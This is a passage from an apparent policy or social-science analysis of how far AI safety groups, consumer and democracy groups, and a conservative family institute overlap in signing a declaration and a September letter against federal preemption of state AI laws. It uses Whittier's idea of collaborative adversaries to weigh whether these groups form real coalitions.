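| Main concern | Organizations on both lists |
|---|---|
| AI safety | Alliance for Secure AI, Encode AI, Future of Life Institute |
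| Consumers, democracy and corporate power | Common Cause, Public Citizen, Tech Oversight Project, Demand Progress (sister organization), Economic Security Project (sister organization) |
| Young people and technology | Design It For Us |
| Families, from a conservative perspective | Institute for Family Studies |

Without its 14 repeated entries, the declaration's list has about 300 organizations. The two texts together have about 310 organizational signatories, of which ten, or about 3 percent, signed both. Excluding the sister organizations, eight signed both, or about 2.6 percent.

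That share is low mainly because the declaration has far more signatories than the letter. Even if every organization on the letter had signed the declaration, the overlap would have been less than 7 percent. The declaration also attracted many organizations with no reason to lobby the Senate, such as a river club, a Christian school and an association of audiobook narrators. Half of the letter's signatories had signed the declaration, which is a more informative measure of the overlap. People from three others (ARI, the Center for AI Safety and Humans in Control) had signed it as individuals.

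Several of the ten could act as brokers. FLI organized the declaration and can reach churches and unions that did not sign the letter. Demand Progress has repeatedly assembled large groups of organizations against preemption. The Institute for Family Studies is the only openly conservative organization on both lists, so the others would find it hard to replace. Encode AI and the Economic Security Project's California affiliate link safety groups with campaigners against corporate power and have worked together on two bills.

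That joint work is much better evidence of a tie than two signatures on the same document. A leader can sign a letter in minutes without speaking to the other signatories. If a researcher counted every pair of signatories as a tie, the September letter would create 190 ties among its 20 organizations, and the declaration would create nearly 45,000. Many of those organizations have probably never heard of each other.

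The ties that matter may depend on a few people. In *Mind the Gap*, 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the connections between safety and ethics research. Removing the 200 best-connected authors from the analysis raised the share of ties within one field from 83 to 90 percent. Ties among campaign groups may be less fragile, since several organizations link the safety groups with consumer and democracy groups. The safety groups' links to conservatives look more fragile. To find out how strong these ties are, researchers would need to know who drafted the texts, who telephones whom, and which organizations share staff or money.

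### Coalition partners or collaborative adversaries

On this evidence, AI safety organizations and their partners may have begun to form real coalitions. The sponsors of the California bills worked together for more than a year on each other's priorities, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition has its own staff. Alternatively, much of the cooperation may fit Whittier's idea of collaborative adversaries, who share one goal but oppose each other's wider aims. The Tech Oversight Project, which hoped for a Democratic Congress, signed the same two texts as the Institute for Family Studies, which works within conservative politics.

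Each reading probably fits some of the groups. The bill sponsors meet most of Whittier's conditions for a coalition, including earlier ties and an agreed way of presenting the issue, but Bannon and Sanders don't. The organizations in between are harder to classify, because they have signed several texts together but may never have given up anything for one another.

The two readings predict different responses to a bill that offers some partners what they want. Suppose Republican senators propose strict protections for children who use chatbots, but no mandatory audits, in exchange for preemption of all other state AI laws. The coalition reading predicts that the Institute for Family Studies would consult the other signatories before replying and press for audits even though its own main demand had been met. If it supported the bill anyway, it would still work with the others afterwards.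 The collaborative adversaries reading predicts that it would accept the offer on its own, and the others might learn of its decision from the news. The same test would apply to the safety groups if Democrats offered them audits and binding standards but left out protections for families.

Past offers don't show whether safety groups will stay loyal to their coalition partners. Most safety groups rejected the draft bill of June 2026, which looked like loyalty, but they also had their own reasons to keep state laws. Public Knowledge and ARI disagreed about the FRONTIER Act and later both signed the September letter, as coalition partners would. But these two groups never disagreed by much, and no offer has yet tested groups that disagree more.
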